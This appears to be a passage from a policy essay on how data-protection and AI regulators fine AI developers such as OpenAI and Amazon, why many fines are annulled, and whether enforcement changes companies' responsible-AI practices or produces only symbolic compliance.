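A large developer with European offices has less reason to feel safe from fines than the headlines suggest, because the ways other companies escaped them are hard to repeat. Clearview's method works for a company with no assets or important customers in Europe, which does not describe Google or Meta. OpenAI won because its Irish subsidiary was recognized during the investigation, and a company that already has a lead authority can't win that way. Regulators can avoid the CNPD's mistake by examining negligence before they impose a fine.

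A developer facing a large fine can expect a long delay before it has to pay. Its lawyers will probably also find new defects in the decision, because a large fine justifies an expensive appeal. Regulators can't reach the smallest companies, and the largest can contest almost every penalty. A medium-sized company with local assets and a limited legal budget may therefore be the most likely to pay.

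These cases can't show how often fines survive in general. Journalists cover the annulment of a record fine much more than the routine payment of a small one, so the best-known cases probably make penalties look weaker than they are.

### Regulation as an argument for budget and staff

A fine affects how a company builds AI only if someone there gets the money, time or authority to do things differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI, published between 2019 and August 2025, on topics such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Most used interviews, with an average of 27 participants.

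More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams are understaffed, and product schedules often leave them time for only superficial tests. Managers tend to object when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

Employees who want more investment in testing can point to the law. Deng and colleagues found that the need to comply with current or expected regulation was a powerful argument because it makes testing a condition of selling the product rather than an optional ethical exercise. The argument works particularly well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Employees also appeal to reputation and customer demand, but many warn that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial compliance.

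Deng and colleagues cite eleven studies for the effect of regulation, far fewer than for the shortage of resources, but researchers in many of the other studies may never have asked about regulation. A bigger problem is that interviewees often had to persuade the executives who set the budget. They know which arguments they used, but the executives might give different reasons for their decisions.

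Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Because the same people were interviewed both times, the change can't be explained by a more concerned group in 2023. But it is hard to tie to any one event, since ChatGPT's release, Italy's suspension of it and the debate over the EU's AI Act all fell within or close to those three years. Habiba and colleagues found that German practitioners had formal requirements to make models explainable, which they traced to regulation, but also to customers, risk management and internal ethics policies.

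Comparisons between countries add some support. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere and often credited EU rules, especially the GDPR. Privacy also ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities, as one would expect if privacy law had directed their attention. National culture may explain part of the difference, since German participants also mentioned a tradition of equity and privacy at work.

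All of this concerns regulation in general. Deng and colleagues' account of how employees win support mentions the GDPR, finance and healthcare rules, and the AI Act, but no fine or order against a particular company. A survey of AI developers, like the one Thornton and colleagues ran in other industries, could ask whether employees remember ChatGPT's suspension in Italy and what, if anything, their own company did in response.

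The studies found that before 2023, developers often tested for unfair bias only after an outside report or a public incident. Some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for problems. A publicized enforcement action might prompt testing too, but a company that tests mainly to avoid embarrassment will neglect harms that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

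It is uncertain how well these findings apply to the largest AI developers. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues say more research is needed on companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, although their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

### How to recognize symbolic compliance

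A company can hire staff and write procedures without changing its products. This is a form of symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies or creating offices that look like obedience while the regulated practice stays much the same. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this in *Working Law*, her book on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws.

As Deng and colleagues summarize the argument, employers respond to a law that is vague about their duties by creating personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts then accept those procedures as evidence of due diligence, even if employers treat workers much as before. Once having a procedure is enough for legal protection, an employer has little reason to check whether it works. This can happen even when the people who run the procedure sincerely believe in it. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy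 compliance.

AI companies face similar conditions, because a duty to "assess and reduce risks" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Studies found that companies in finance, healthcare and human resources had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided expert staff or systematic support for it. Regulators can make the same mistake as Edelman's courts. Italy's regulator counted ChatGPT's age gate in OpenAI's favor, even though the gate relied on users to report their own age.

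Deng and colleagues suggest asking companies to justify their trade-offs and demonstrate how they acted on the risks they found. For an AI developer, that could mean the following:

| What the company can point to | What would show that it matters |
|---|---|
| A safety committee | The committee can delay a release and has sometimes done so |
| A published testing framework | Test results have led to changes in a model or its release date |
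| A completed risk assessment | Staff wrote it early enough to affect the design, and can name what changed |
| A form for objecting to the use of personal data | Outsiders submit requests and find that the model's answers change |
| A larger safety budget | Staff and computing power for testing grow along with those for development |

A committee that has never delayed a release may be powerless, or engineers may fix problems early because they know it would object. Independent tests of the finished product can help show which is true. If the committee approves everything and outsiders keep finding serious faults, it is probably powerless.

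Procedures can also become more meaningful over time. Studies published since 2023 describe teams with established methods for fairness testing. Some of these teams consider bias before they build anything. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation. A new safety office that achieves little in its first year may still support the work of later employees.

### The argument over signalling

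Skeptics see high-profile enforcement mainly as publicity for the regulator. Courts annulled the fines on OpenAI and Amazon within a week of each other, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, and Ofcom has collected less than 2% of its fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary summarizes Europe's response to ChatGPT's launch as "a lot of noise, one fine, zero survivors". It also recounts an official from another European authority saying that a decision on OpenAI was ready and about to appear, but no such decision followed.

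Timing gives regulators a reason to behave this way. An announcement attracts attention immediately, while an annulment may come years later, when different officials are in charge. The author's post about Italy's fine on OpenAI received more than 64,000 views or similar impressions on LinkedIn. A regulator can therefore benefit from a case it later loses, though this incentive does not prove that any regulator chose a case for the publicity.

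Defenders of enforcement can accept all this and still say that a failed fine can clarify the law, build the regulator's credibility and support later rules. The commentary itself argues that regulators changed products without a lasting fine.

Whether a failed fine clarifies the law depends on which questions the court decides. In Amazon's case, the court ruled on the company's conduct as well as the fine, so other platforms now know that relying on legitimate interest for targeted advertising is risky. Clearview's case has clarified which foreign companies British privacy law covers, and the ICO says the 2025 ruling will guide future cases, unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. The Italian judgment on OpenAI concerned only jurisdiction, so developers learned nothing from it about whether they can lawfully train a model on personal data.

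The claim about credibility is harder to defend. Regulators earn a reputation for strictness by winning cases and collecting fines, and companies can easily read about it when they fail to do either. But an authority that can suspend a product depends less on fines for its credibility, and losing a case can improve later ones. European authorities now know they have to establish negligence, so their next large fine may be more likely to survive an appeal.

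Failed enforcement can support new rules by showing that a regulator lacks a power it needs. Ofcom's unpaid fines gave it a concrete reason to ask for the power to seek restrictions on providers that don't pay. But so far Ofcom has only suggested its proposals to a parliamentary committee, and lawmakers could just as well conclude that the regulator should choose its targets more carefully.

The skeptical view also separates signalling from changing behavior too sharply. General deterrence always depends on a signal to other companies. Deng and colleagues found that the expectation of regulation alone leads companies to assign staff and write policies. But the signal in those studies came mostly from new laws, and employees may find it harder to win a budget by citing a law if their managers notice that nobody pays the fines.

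If the CNPD fines Amazon again in its next decision and the fine survives appeal, large companies would see that winning on procedural grounds only delays the penalty. If it imposes no fine, Amazon will have paid no penalty for advertising practices that the court found unlawful, though it did eventually change them.
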